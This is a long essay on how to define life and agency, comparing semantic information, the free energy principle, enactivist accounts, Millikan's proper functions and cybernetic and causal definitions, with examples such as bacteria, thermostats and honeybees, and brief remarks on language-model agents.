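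The amount of semantic information changes less across the rows than its value does. It is one bit in the first three rows and zero in the others. The zero in the last row is the oddest result, because the system still has to go left to survive. It occurs because the food never moves, which leaves no correlation to scramble. The measure therefore captures how a system responds to surroundings that vary, but not how well it suits surroundings that stay the same.

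The result also depends on where we draw the boundary. If we draw it around both the system and the food, the correlation between them is internal, and scrambling the combined system's link with the outside has no effect. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary, the time and the starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. They propose that this search might identify agents automatically, but they leave it for future work. It isn't obvious that a single animal would score higher than a herd.

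Accounts also differ on where the measure of viability comes from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) write that the scientist chooses it. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-wrote, instead presents viability as emerging from the dynamics of the agent and its environment. The 2018 wording seems more accurate, because physics determines what happens to a system, but somebody has to decide which outcomes count as its survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their choice of entropy by arguing that every physical system has one, whereas most measures of success apply only to particular situations, and that a system can achieve hardly any goal without existing. These points make the choice less arbitrary, but they don't show that the standard comes from the system itself.

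### What researchers have done with it

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough application. It simulates a foraging agent that burns fuel as it crosses a field. The agent travels in a straight line until food comes within sensing range, then turns towards it. It must get closer to pick the food up. The researchers measured viability as the agent's expected lifetime and scrambled its information by adding random errors to the direction its sensor gave. They ran 10,000 agents at each of 200 levels of error.

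Small errors made almost no difference, but beyond a critical level the agents' lifetimes dropped sharply. This threshold comes from geometry. Suppose an agent can sense food from ten times as far away as it can pick it up. If it heads for food at the edge of its sensing range, it will pass close enough to pick it up as long as its direction is off by less than about 5.7 degrees. Specifying a direction that precisely takes about 5 bits, and more precision is nearly useless. The threshold stayed the same when the agents searched for food in other ways, such as wandering at random.

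Researchers often simplify the method when they apply it to more complicated systems. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) model a planet whose black and white daisies regulate its temperature by absorbing or reflecting starlight. The model's four main variables can be divided between agent and environment in 14 ways. The researchers chose the daisies as the agent and measured viability as the share of the habitable area that daisies cover. They left out the scrambling because it would have taken too much computation, so their results describe correlations but don't show which ones the daisies need to persist.

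Other researchers measure success at a task instead of survival. The synthetic cells built so far are not alive, so *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* measures how well they do a set job, such as making a toxin that kills cancer cells. Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, measure the effect of a drug. Their model's system is a cancer cell, but information counts as meaningful if it serves the treatment. These measures may be useful to engineers, but the designer sets the goal, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

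### Rocks, hurricanes and thermostats

Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate their measure with three cases. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year, so their information has almost no value. If we move hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean under cool air, they are about as strong an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food to random parts of the forest, they can't find it and are more likely to starve. The measure therefore separates birds from rocks and also from hurricanes, which the thermodynamic test for life could not distinguish from birds.

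The hurricane result depends on the choice of surroundings, however. Hurricanes form over warm water. If the surroundings also included cold seas and dry land, and the experiment lasted a week, scrambling would put some hurricanes where they would soon die out. The correlation between hurricanes and warm water would then have value. A hurricane doesn't sense warm water and move towards it, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a bird, but this adds a condition about how the system gets and uses its information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert partly allow for this by also measuring information that a system acquires over time, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food.

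The result for a thermostat depends on what we count as the system. The device itself lasts just as long if its temperature readings are wrong, so they have no value for its survival. But if the system is the whole heated room, correct readings keep it within one degree, while scrambled ones might leave it anywhere in a range of 16 degrees. Scrambling the readings therefore raises the room's entropy from 0 to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so on the negative-entropy measure they are worth 4 bits of viability to the room. Most people would say that a cold room still exists, but the formula doesn't measure whether it does.

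Mules are not a problem for this measure, because a mule that knows where to find water lives longer whether or not it can breed. A dried spore behaves like a rock over a month, but its response to water and nutrients may matter over a longer period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for life but perhaps not sufficient.

To apply the measure to a language-model agent, we would first have to decide which part of it is the system, what counts as its survival, and over what period to measure it. We could then scramble the information among many running agents, so that one repairing a website, for example, might receive the error logs of a different site. That agent would fail at the repair, but in an ordinary set-up it would run for just as long, because its operator pays for the computer and decides when to stop it. The logs would therefore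 carry no semantic information for it.

If the operator shut down agents that failed, the same logs would affect the agent's survival and would count as semantic information. The definition allows survival to depend on someone else's decision, as it does for a dog that must do tricks to be fed. If we instead measured success at the task, as with the synthetic cells, any useful agent would have semantic information, and we would learn only that the agent is useful.

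### Markov blankets

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed the free energy principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to things that persist in general. The principle needs a boundary between a thing and the rest of the world, and Friston borrowed one from statistics. A set of variables b is a Markov blanket between internal variables μ and external variables η if μ and η are independent once we know b:

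p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

For example, suppose it rains on half of all days. A sensor outside a house is right about the rain 90% of the time, and a lamp indoors matches the sensor 90% of the time. The lamp then matches the weather 82% of the time, so the two are correlated. But someone who can read the sensor learns nothing more about the weather from the lamp. If the sensor indicates rain, the chance of rain is 90% whether the lamp is on or off. The sensor is therefore a Markov blanket between the weather and the lamp.

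Friston divides a Markov blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A bacterium's surface receptors might be sensory states and its flagella active states.

### Two kinds of free energy

The free energy in Friston's principle is not the kind that can do work. Thermodynamic free energy is measured in joules. Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, measured in bits or similar units, that compares a guess with some data. If s is the sensory data and q is a guess about the external states η, it is

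F = −log₂ p(s) + D(q(η) ‖ p(η | s))

The first term is the surprisal of the data, which is larger when the data are less probable. The second measures how far the guess is from the best possible conclusion from the data. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprisal.

In the rain example, the sensor indicates rain half the time, so a reading of rain has a surprisal of 1 bit. After seeing that reading, someone who still puts the chance of rain at 50% has a variational free energy of 1.74 bits, while someone who puts it at 90% has the minimum, 1 bit.

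Variational and thermodynamic free energy share a name because they have the same mathematical form, an average energy minus an entropy term. In the variational version, the "energy" is only a measure of improbability. A laptop can lower its variational free energy by improving its rain forecast while its battery runs down. Kiefer (2025) emphasises this difference in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, arguing that a digital simulation can use the formulas of free energy minimisation without its own physical dynamics following them, as he thinks an organism's do.

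### From persisting to inferring

Friston's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A thing that persists keeps to a limited range of states, as a person's temperature stays near 37 °C. We can therefore describe it by a steady-state distribution, which gives the long-run probability of finding it in each state.
2. Random disturbances keep pushing it towards less probable states, so its own dynamics must on average bring it back. Its average motion has two parts, a drift towards more probable states and a circulation among equally probable ones. A marble rolling round a bowl does both.
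3. The surprisal of a state is low where its probability is high, so the drift lowers surprisal.
4. If the thing has a Markov blanket, each state of the blanket goes with an average internal state and with a set of probabilities for what is outside. We can pair these up and treat the internal state as if it encoded a guess about the outside.
5. If that guess matches the real probabilities, variational free energy equals surprisal. By lowering its surprisal, the thing also lowers its variational free energy, as if it were inferring what is outside.

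On this reading, changes in the internal states look like perception, and changes in the active states look like action that keeps the thing in its usual states. A fish on a riverbank is in a state of high surprisal because fish are rarely found there, regardless of what the fish feels.

### Whether the mathematics works

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked Friston's early version of the argument, published in 2013. They found that papers defined a Markov blanket in ways that were not equivalent, and that the equations of motion could not generally be rewritten as the argument required without further assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the central result. Where the result did hold, the guess had to equal the true probabilities given the blanket, so they thought Friston had not justified calling the process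 inference.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that, of the criticisms, "some are correct and none confound" the principle. They discussed how the circulating part of the motion links different sets of states, and distinguished exact from approximate inference. The distinction is a fair reply to the complaint about inference, since a guess that is always right can still count as exact inference. The discussion of circulation is more of a concession, because if the argument needs special conditions on the circulation, it doesn't follow just from a thing persisting and having a boundary.

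Miguel Aguilera and colleagues then studied how often the conditions hold in about the simplest suitable systems, where each variable responds in proportion to the others and random noise disturbs them all. The Markov blanket and the restrictions on circulation held only for a narrow range of settings, which required an unusual symmetry between perception and action. They also objected that the argument assumes the motion of a system's average state equals the average of its motions. The two generally differ because a system's present state depends on the history of its interactions.

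Memory can prevent a system from having a Markov blanket. Suppose the lamp in the rain example stayed on for an hour after each rain signal. It would then carry information about recent weather, and so about the present weather, that the current sensor reading lacks. The sensor would no longer be a Markov blanket, even though the weather still affected the lamp only through it. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports the same kind of failure in two standard physical models. In one of them, systems further from equilibrium tended to be further from having a blanket. This makes it harder to base a theory of life on Markov blankets, because organisms are far from equilibrium.

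Friston published a reply to Aguilera and colleagues titled "Very particular". Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa, who have both worked with him, accepted that a lack of direct contact doesn't guarantee a blanket, and worked out when it does for systems whose steady state follows a bell curve. Dalton Sakthivadivel argued that approximate blankets should be common in systems with very many parts and few connections. On memory, Friston and colleagues replied that a system can have a blanket in its long-run distribution and still be affected for a while by where it started. They have also restated the principle for whole histories, which resolves the problem of the lamp's memory because the sensor's history includes every past reading.

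These replies make the principle easier to defend but less sweeping. Aguilera and colleagues seem right that anyone who applies it to a particular organism must first show that the conditions hold. Biehl and colleagues did not claim to have refuted the general idea.

### A boundary in the model or in the world

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets". In statistics, a Markov blanket is a tool for identifying which variables a modeller can ignore. They argue that Friston and others have come to treat it as a physical boundary between an organism and its surroundings without defending the change. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket".

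In the rain example, the statistical boundary can move even though nothing in the house changes. If the modeller learns that damp air can also switch the lamp on directly, she has to add humidity to the model, and the sensor alone is no longer a Markov blanket.

In 2022, Friston, Maxwell Ramstead and Sakthivadivel denied that this use of the principle confuses a map with the territory. They see the principle as a way of modelling things as if those things were modelling their surroundings. This answers the charge of confusion, but it weakens any claim that blankets reveal where organisms end. If a blanket is part of a way of modelling, we need a further reason to draw the boundary around the cell. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) suggests a middle position, in which the two uses of blankets lie on a continuum.

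### What the principle leaves out

The principle doesn't separate living things from other things that persist, and it isn't meant to. In 2018 Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues gave the example of two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam. Each moves the other slightly through the beam until they swing in step, so each can be described as inferring the other's motion. Kirchhoff and colleagues call this "mere active inference" and reserve the term "autonomy" for systems whose models extend into the future and let them compare the results of possible actions.

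That extra condition would exclude pendulums, stones and ordinary thermostats, but the principle alone would not. A system can also meet the condition by planning, even if it does nothing to stay alive. A chess program, for example, compares the results of possible moves, though losing doesn't damage it. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions. They think the important question is whether a system regenerates its own organisation and would otherwise fall apart, so they use Markov blankets and active inference only as modelling tools.

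Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account of semantic information is better on this point than Friston's argument, which starts by assuming that the system persists. They disturb the system to find out what its persistence depends on.

We might apply the free energy principle to a language-model agent by treating incoming text as its sensory states and outgoing text and commands as its active states. But an agent working through a task keeps adding to its record until it stops, so it has no obvious steady state. Its notes also carry information from earlier inputs, as the slow lamp does. The version of the principle for whole histories could deal with the notes. But if we count the weights among the internal states, the history would have to include training, because that is when information about the world entered the weights.

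In Friston's argument, surprisal measures how improbable a thing's own states are, given the states it usually occupies. Training a language model lowers a different surprisal, which measures how improbable the next word of a text is according to the model's predictions. A model could predict text extremely well without doing anything to prevent its own deletion.

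## From keeping oneself alive to being an agent

Knowing what a system needs in order to persist does not tell us whether it acts. A lawn needs rain, but it does nothing to make the rain fall. Even so, a group of philosophers and biologists known as enactivists, many of them influenced by Varela, trace action back to self-maintenance. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A precarious system would run down if its own activity stopped, so it has something at stake.
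2. Some states are therefore good for it and others bad, whatever an observer thinks.
3. When it changes its exchanges with its surroundings so as to stay in the good states, it is acting.

On this view, a bacterium can be an agent but a thermostat can't, because a thermostat's continued existence doesn't depend on what it does. The second step is the hardest to defend.

### Kant, Jonas and adaptivity

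In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant compared organisms with watches. One wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and a watch never replaces a missing part. A tree, by contrast, makes its own leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant thought we can make sense of a tree only by thinking of its parts as existing for the sake of one another. But he treated purpose as a guide for studying organisms and did not claim to know that they really have purposes, so his view is weaker than the one the enactivists need.

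In the 1960s the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism, unlike a stone, has to keep replacing its matter to stay the same thing, so it can never rest. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), quote his remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela used Jonas's ideas to argue that autopoietic systems have purposes, which Maturana and Varela had denied thirty years earlier.

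Autopoiesis alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a system either has it or lacks it. Suppose a cell dies if its fuel falls below 10 units. If it behaves the same way at 40 units as at 11, it is autopoietic until it dies, but its behaviour doesn't distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one. Di Paolo (2005) therefore added a further requirement, adaptivity, in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. An adaptive system can register whether its state is moving towards or away from the limits of its viability, and can reverse a move towards them before it reaches them. An adaptive cell might start searching for food when its fuel falls to 20 units.

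The membrane in the 1974 simulation of autopoiesis is not adaptive in this sense, because its repairs depend on chance.

Di Paolo also used adaptivity to describe how an action unfolds. The action begins when the system senses a bad trend, builds as the system responds, succeeds when the trend reverses, and ends when the response switches off.

### Individuality, asymmetry and normativity

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition. They complained that most existing ones relied on words as unclear as "agent". A standard AI textbook, for instance, called an agent anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, but left perceiving and acting unexplained. They proposed three conditions:

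- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without an observer to draw the line.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system itself changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other.
- **Normativity:** it does so according to a standard that comes from its own organisation and that it can fail to meet.

They defend the first condition with a regress argument. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up one "workplace" only because somebody treats them as one. If every individual depended on an observer in this way, each observer would need another, and so on without end. Some things must therefore individuate themselves, and organisms are the obvious candidates.

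Asymmetry is harder to pin down than it looks. We might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. We might instead look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. But a woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in almost the same way, except in the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settled for a weaker idea, which they call modulation:

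dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third distinguishes them, because during some interval T the agent changes p, a subset of those conditions. The diver's muscles change her contact with the rock, and gravity then makes her fall. Barandiaran and colleagues call this treatment incomplete. It also leaves the modeller some freedom, since one modeller may treat as a variable what another treats as a condition.

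They applied the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the change? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

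The person with the tremor is still an agent when she pours a cup of tea, because the definition applies to one interaction at a time. A system is an agent for a particular interaction if it meets two requirements. It must be a network of processes in which each depends on another, enables another, and would run down on its own. It must also modulate the interaction in a way that helps maintain some of those processes.

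The first requirement closely resembles closure of constraints, but the processes need not be chemical. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow networks of nerve activity, habits or social practices. They therefore regard life as unnecessary for agency but sufficient for it, at least when an organism has to regulate its surroundings to survive. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

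### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

*E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and then swims in a new, roughly random direction. Receptors on its surface let the cell compare the current concentration of a sugar with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the concentration is rising, the cell delays its next tumble.

This is enough to carry it towards food. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when it is going up the gradient and 1 second when it is going down. One run each way takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. Including two tumbles, this takes 2.7 seconds, so the cell climbs at about 3.7 micrometres a second. It does this without any information about where it is. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, the cell senses the gradient only as a series of rising and falling concentrations.

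The bacterium seems to meet all three conditions. It makes its own enzymes and membrane. It affects which water it swims into by changing how its flagella turn. It needs sugar, so swimming away from it would be a failure by a standard that comes from the cell.

But in 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutants of *E. coli* that could not metabolise galactose still swam towards it, and that normal cells swam towards a similar sugar they could not use. The receptors detect the shape of a molecule, whether or not it benefits the cell. In this respect they resemble a thermostat's sensor.

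Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and in a footnote they rule out regulation by a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. Read strictly, the footnote excludes much of the best-studied behaviour of *E. coli*, the bacterium researchers know best. *E. coli* also has a receptor that responds to the cell's own energy supply, and the swimming this receptor guides fits the definition better. A defender could reply that swimming towards galactose normally does help the cell. That is true, but it relies on a standard of what is normal, which the cell's present self-maintenance does not provide.

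### From persistence to norms

The second step of the argument is plausible in a modest sense. Water is good for a plant and salt is bad for it, even if nobody cares about the plant. The enactivists need more, because an agent's norms are supposed to explain what it is trying to do, and "good for staying alive" covers only part of that. Nathaniel Barrett, who traces the idea from Jonas through Weber and Varela to Di Paolo, objects that enactive norms, as explicitly defined, are purely negative. They cover only what an organism must avoid to stay alive, so they don't explain why a well-fed otter plays with a stone.

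Barandiaran and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that an imbalance can prompt action even if it doesn't directly threaten the agent's existence, as long as responding to it prevents more direct threats. Behaviour that shortens life is a harder problem for them.

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, her barbed sting lodges in the skin and tears out of her body, and she dies. Her attack doesn't help maintain any process in her, so by the definition she is not an agent when she stings. A wasp does count as an agent when it stings, because it can usually pull its sting out again. The natural reply is that the colony is the self-maintaining individual. This fits honeybees quite well, because workers rarely breed and depend on the hive. But it makes the colony the agent and the bee something like one of its immune cells.

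A parent who drowns while saving a child has no colony to preserve. An enactivist could reply that the parent acts to preserve a different self, made up of commitments and habits that sustain one another and would collapse if the child died. People do describe such choices this way. But the parent's commitments also end when the parent dies. The reply also makes the theory too easy to defend, because we can find some larger or smaller self that almost any sacrifice preserves.

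A terminally ill patient who arranges an assisted death acts deliberately. The patient aims to die, so continued existence can't be the standard of success for this action. The best response is to separate the origin of aims from their content. Perhaps only a self-maintaining being can have aims, but such a being can aim at anything, including its own death.

That seems reasonable, but it means dropping the requirement that an action help to maintain the agent. Precariousness then no longer explains why saving the child, rather than something else, counts as success. If an aim can have nothing to do with survival, we also need a separate argument that only self-maintaining things can have aims.

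### Past selection as the source of norms

The philosopher Ruth Millikan derived norms from history instead. In her account, developed from 1984, a thing has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier things that did something, and it exists partly because they did it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is their function. A thing can have a function that it seldom performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them fail to do so.

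This account easily explains why a bee stings. Stinging drove raiders from the hive and so protected the queens, who passed on the genes for it. The account also explains why many parents risk their lives for their children. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so if all the lives have equal prospects of future offspring, a parent who runs a 20% risk of dying to save one child puts 0.2 of a life at stake for a return worth 0.5. The account also explains why it is a mistake for *E. coli* to swim towards a useless sugar. The receptor that detects the sugar exists because following such molecules fed the cell's ancestors.

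The assisted death is no easier for Millikan to explain than it is for the enactivists. She can say that evolved capacities for learning and reasoning produce new goals, whose functions derive from those of the capacities. This explanation is also indirect, and it doesn't show that selection favours the goal itself.

Millikan's account implies that if an exact copy of a bacterium formed by chance from loose chemicals, its receptors would have no function and so could not malfunction, even though it would swim, feed and starve just as other bacteria do. Donald Davidson's imaginary Swampman, a human duplicate created by lightning, raises the same difficulty, and Millikan accepts the result. Most people will find it hard to believe that starving is bad for one bacterium but not for its exact duplicate.

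Selection can also supply a norm that is bad for the organism. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA, the *t* haplotype, that disables sperm lacking it and so passes to most of a male carrier's young. Many mice with two copies die before birth. On Millikan's account, the DNA's function is to disable the other sperm, though this does the mouse no good.

Selection therefore explains better than self-maintenance why a behaviour has its particular target, but self-maintenance is better at explaining who is worse off when the behaviour misses that target. Neither account of norms is enough for agency. A heart has a function but nobody thinks it is an agent, so anyone who adopts Millikan's norms still needs something like the other two conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues propose.

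### Goals from feedback

Other definitions do not mention survival. In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that we may interpret as directed to a goal. A goal was a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback, in which the object responds to the difference between its present state and the goal. They defined purpose rather than agency, but their definition has influenced most later attempts to explain goals mechanically.

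A thermostat passes easily. If the target is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the 3-degree difference turns on the heating. The bacterium fits less exactly. Its movements affect the concentrations it senses, which is feedback, but it responds to changes in those concentrations over time, not to its distance from a target. It passes only if we count climbing the gradient as the goal.

One of their own examples is a torpedo that homes in on its target. It seeks a goal but destroys itself when it succeeds, which makes it very unlike an enactive agent, whose actions help keep it in existence.

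### The intentional stance and a way to calculate it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we assume that it is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to satisfy those wants. For Dennett, a thing really has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour reliably and in detail from the intentional stance.

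Dennett excludes cases where the intentional stance predicts only what we already knew. For example, we can predict that a lectern will stay put without supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the world and believes it is already there. He accepts a thermostat, which "wants" 20 degrees and "believes" that the room is too cold, as a very simple case, separated from us by many small steps. A bacterium that "wants" sugar is another simple case. A one-line rule predicts the behaviour of both as well as the intentional stance does.

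In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and two colleagues made that comparison precise. They describe a device by a rule that takes it from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that its outputs serve. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent, given its behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = w_A P_A / (w_A P_A + w_D P_D)

P_A is the probability of the observed behaviour under all the agent descriptions taken together, and P_D is its probability under all the device descriptions. The weights w_A and w_D are the probabilities we assigned to agent and device descriptions before observing the behaviour.

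Suppose we give device and agent descriptions equal weight, and halve a description's probability for each bit of its length. If a 10-bit rule and a 14-bit goal each predict a thermostat perfectly, and we ignore all other descriptions, the odds are 2⁴ = 16 to 1 in favour of a device, so the probability of an agent is 1/17, or about 6%. These lengths are invented, but the device description probably is the shorter one, because "turn on below 20" is shorter than a goal together with a method of pursuing it. The bacterium would probably count as a device too, since "tumble later when the sugar is rising" is also short. A dog that finds a new way round each obstacle to reach the same bowl would count as an agent, because the rule gets longer with every obstacle while the goal stays the same.

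The answer depends on which rules and goals we consider and how much behaviour we have seen. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

### Robust optimisation and changed consequences

Alex Flint's essay "The ground of optimization" (2020) starts from a whole physical system rather than an agent inside one. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way.

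A thermostat, its heater and a cold room form such a system. If somebody opens a window for a while, the room still ends up at 20 degrees. A bacterium in a dish with sugar at one end is another. If we push it back, it swims towards the sugar again. A ball in a bowl also fits the definition, which is therefore too broad to define agency, though Flint did not offer it for that purpose. He also compares optimising systems by the range of disturbances they can absorb and by how easily a small change would give them a new target. The thermostat is easier to retarget than the bacterium, since we can turn its dial, whereas we would have to alter one of the cell's receptors.

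*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. To test for this, we draw a causal graph with variables for the system's actions, their results, and the mechanisms behind both. We then change the mechanism that leads from actions to results and see whether the mechanism that produces the actions changes in response.

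Kenton and colleagues consider what happens when someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. When the room is cold, the thermostat switches on the cooler and makes the room colder. It never adapts, so they don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as one.

The bacterium likewise fails the test alone but passes it together with its lineage, which is where Millikan thought its norms came from. If we reversed the link between its receptors and its motors, so that rising sugar made it tumble sooner, it would drift away from food, and nothing in the cell would correct the error. But over many generations in an environment where swimming toward sugar mattered, mutants that did so would take over. A rat that learns to press a different lever when we switch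 the rewards passes the test on its own.

The definitions based on feedback, the intentional stance and robust optimisation count both the thermostat and the bacterium as agents, though with some reservations. The causal test excludes both, and the calculation by Orseau and colleagues probably does too. Only the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues clearly separates them. People who are sure that a bacterium is an agent and a thermostat isn't may take this as evidence for the enactivists' view. But their intuition may be a response to the fact that the bacterium is alive, in which case it is no further evidence about agency.

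### Are organisms in general agents?

A John Templeton Foundation report on biological agency (2023) describes a film from the late 1950s in which a neutrophil, a human immune cell, crawls among red blood cells after a single bacterium. The neutrophil follows the bacterium as it zigzags and eventually engulfs it. The report defines agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, and says that biologists have no widely accepted theory of what agency is or how it arises.

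James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, thinks biologists don't need a concept of agency. In 2025 he and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". They argue that "agency" is either a new name for things biologists already study or a vague holistic power that explains no more than the old "vital force" did. Saying that an organism did something because of its agency would then be circular. *Is Life Just Different?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, describes their case and the replies to it.

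DiFrisco adds that the word comes from talk about people, who have intentions and deliberate, so using it for simple organisms suggests that they have hidden mental powers. He accepts that organisms are goal-directed, but attributes this to natural selection. He says we can't test the claim that an organism sets its own goals unless it can report its mental states.

The biologist Sonia Sultan replies that there is nothing "spooky" about her proposal. In 2022 she, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to conditions. They did not mean conscious desire, and Sultan considers it a testable hypothesis that such agency exists. Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist, holds that all organisms can be causes in their own right. A hare's genes may make it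 cautious, but according to the essay they probably don't determine whether it runs left or right when a fox appears. DiFrisco can answer that a mechanism in the hare determines which way it runs, and that a mechanism can take account of circumstances and experience.

DiFrisco's claim about testing seems too strong. Adler could test whether a sugar's value to the cell guided its swimming, even though bacteria can't report anything, and Kenton's test requires only changing the consequences of behaviour. But these examples support the other half of DiFrisco's dilemma. Adler was studying receptors, and psychologists who switch the rewards on two levers say they are studying learning. Neither had to call the cell or the animal an agent. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, similarly complains that "agency" is often a fancy synonym for plasticity, the familiar ability of organisms to respond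 differently in different conditions.

Supporters also argue that if some animals try a new food, they change which traits selection favours in their descendants. Quanta Magazine takes this as a sign that conventional evolutionary theory already includes agency. The effect is real, but animals that sampled foods at random could also produce it, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond variable behaviour.

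The concept of agency would be useful if it allowed comparisons that the separate sciences of receptors, nerves and learning can't make. Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter proposes measuring different dimensions of agency, but there is no agreed measure yet, and there may never be a single one. *We are confused about agency*, an essay about AI safety research, suggests that agency resembles life in having some general principles and many different mechanisms. One commenter replies that biologists before Darwin could have said much the same, and they turned out to be missing fundamental ideas.

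### Two attempts to loosen or extend the tie

Two recent theories keep the connection between life and agency but deny that the drive to stay alive is enough to explain it.

In an August 2025 paper, Kiefer defines agency as the capacity to originate change. He argues that organisms are driven most fundamentally by a tendency towards variety, or entropy, which their bodies and evolved drives constrain. He counts self-preservation as one of those constraints, not as the essence of agency. He observes that preserving a narrow local structure above all else is characteristic of cancer.

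One of the measures he draws on is called empowerment, the information that an agent's actions A carry about the states S that follow:

I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Suppose a room has four doors, and an animal is equally likely to choose any of them. If each door reliably leads to a different place, H(S) is 2 bits and H(S|A) is zero, so empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same place, both terms are zero, so empowerment is zero. If each door leads to one of four places at random, both terms are 2 bits, and empowerment is again zero. An agent that seeks empowerment therefore seeks states where it has many options and its choice affects the outcome. This could explain play and curiosity better than a rule against dying does.

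Kiefer also notes that people deliberately change their own drives, for example through years of meditation, and takes this as evidence that human motivation has no fixed goal underlying it. His theory can accommodate the parent and the dying patient, because it does not require their actions to preserve them. But the general tendency towards entropy explains very little about why they act as they do. Kiefer grants that specific values work as constraints, so those constraints have to explain why the parent saves this child. He also accepts a fire as an elementary form of life and thinks that agency extends about as far as life in this broad sense. Anyone who rejects Flint's example of a ball in a bowl will have the same objection to Kiefer's fire.

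López-Díaz and Gershenson, writing in June 2026, keep self-maintenance as the foundation but ask for more. They think that persistence and a tendency to return to a preferred state are too common to suffice for agency, and they name Barandiaran and colleagues among those who rely on them. That is a little unfair, since Barandiaran and colleagues also require a self-sustaining network, which a thermostat lacks. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions:

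- Autonomy is roughly closure of constraints.
- Goal-directedness means that it tends to maintain what keeps it viable.
- Agency begins when the system's own organisation lets it anticipate, so that it changes its exchanges with its surroundings in the light of possible futures.
- Open-endedness means that it can rebuild the norms, senses and means of action that define its future viability.

They use "anticipation" to mean that traces of a cell's recent past can influence what it does before trouble fully arrives, not that the cell has foresight or a separate predicting device. The traces can have this influence because the cell's constraints act and wear out at different rates. A bacterium's few seconds of chemical memory are a plausible example, since a rising sugar concentration usually means more sugar ahead.

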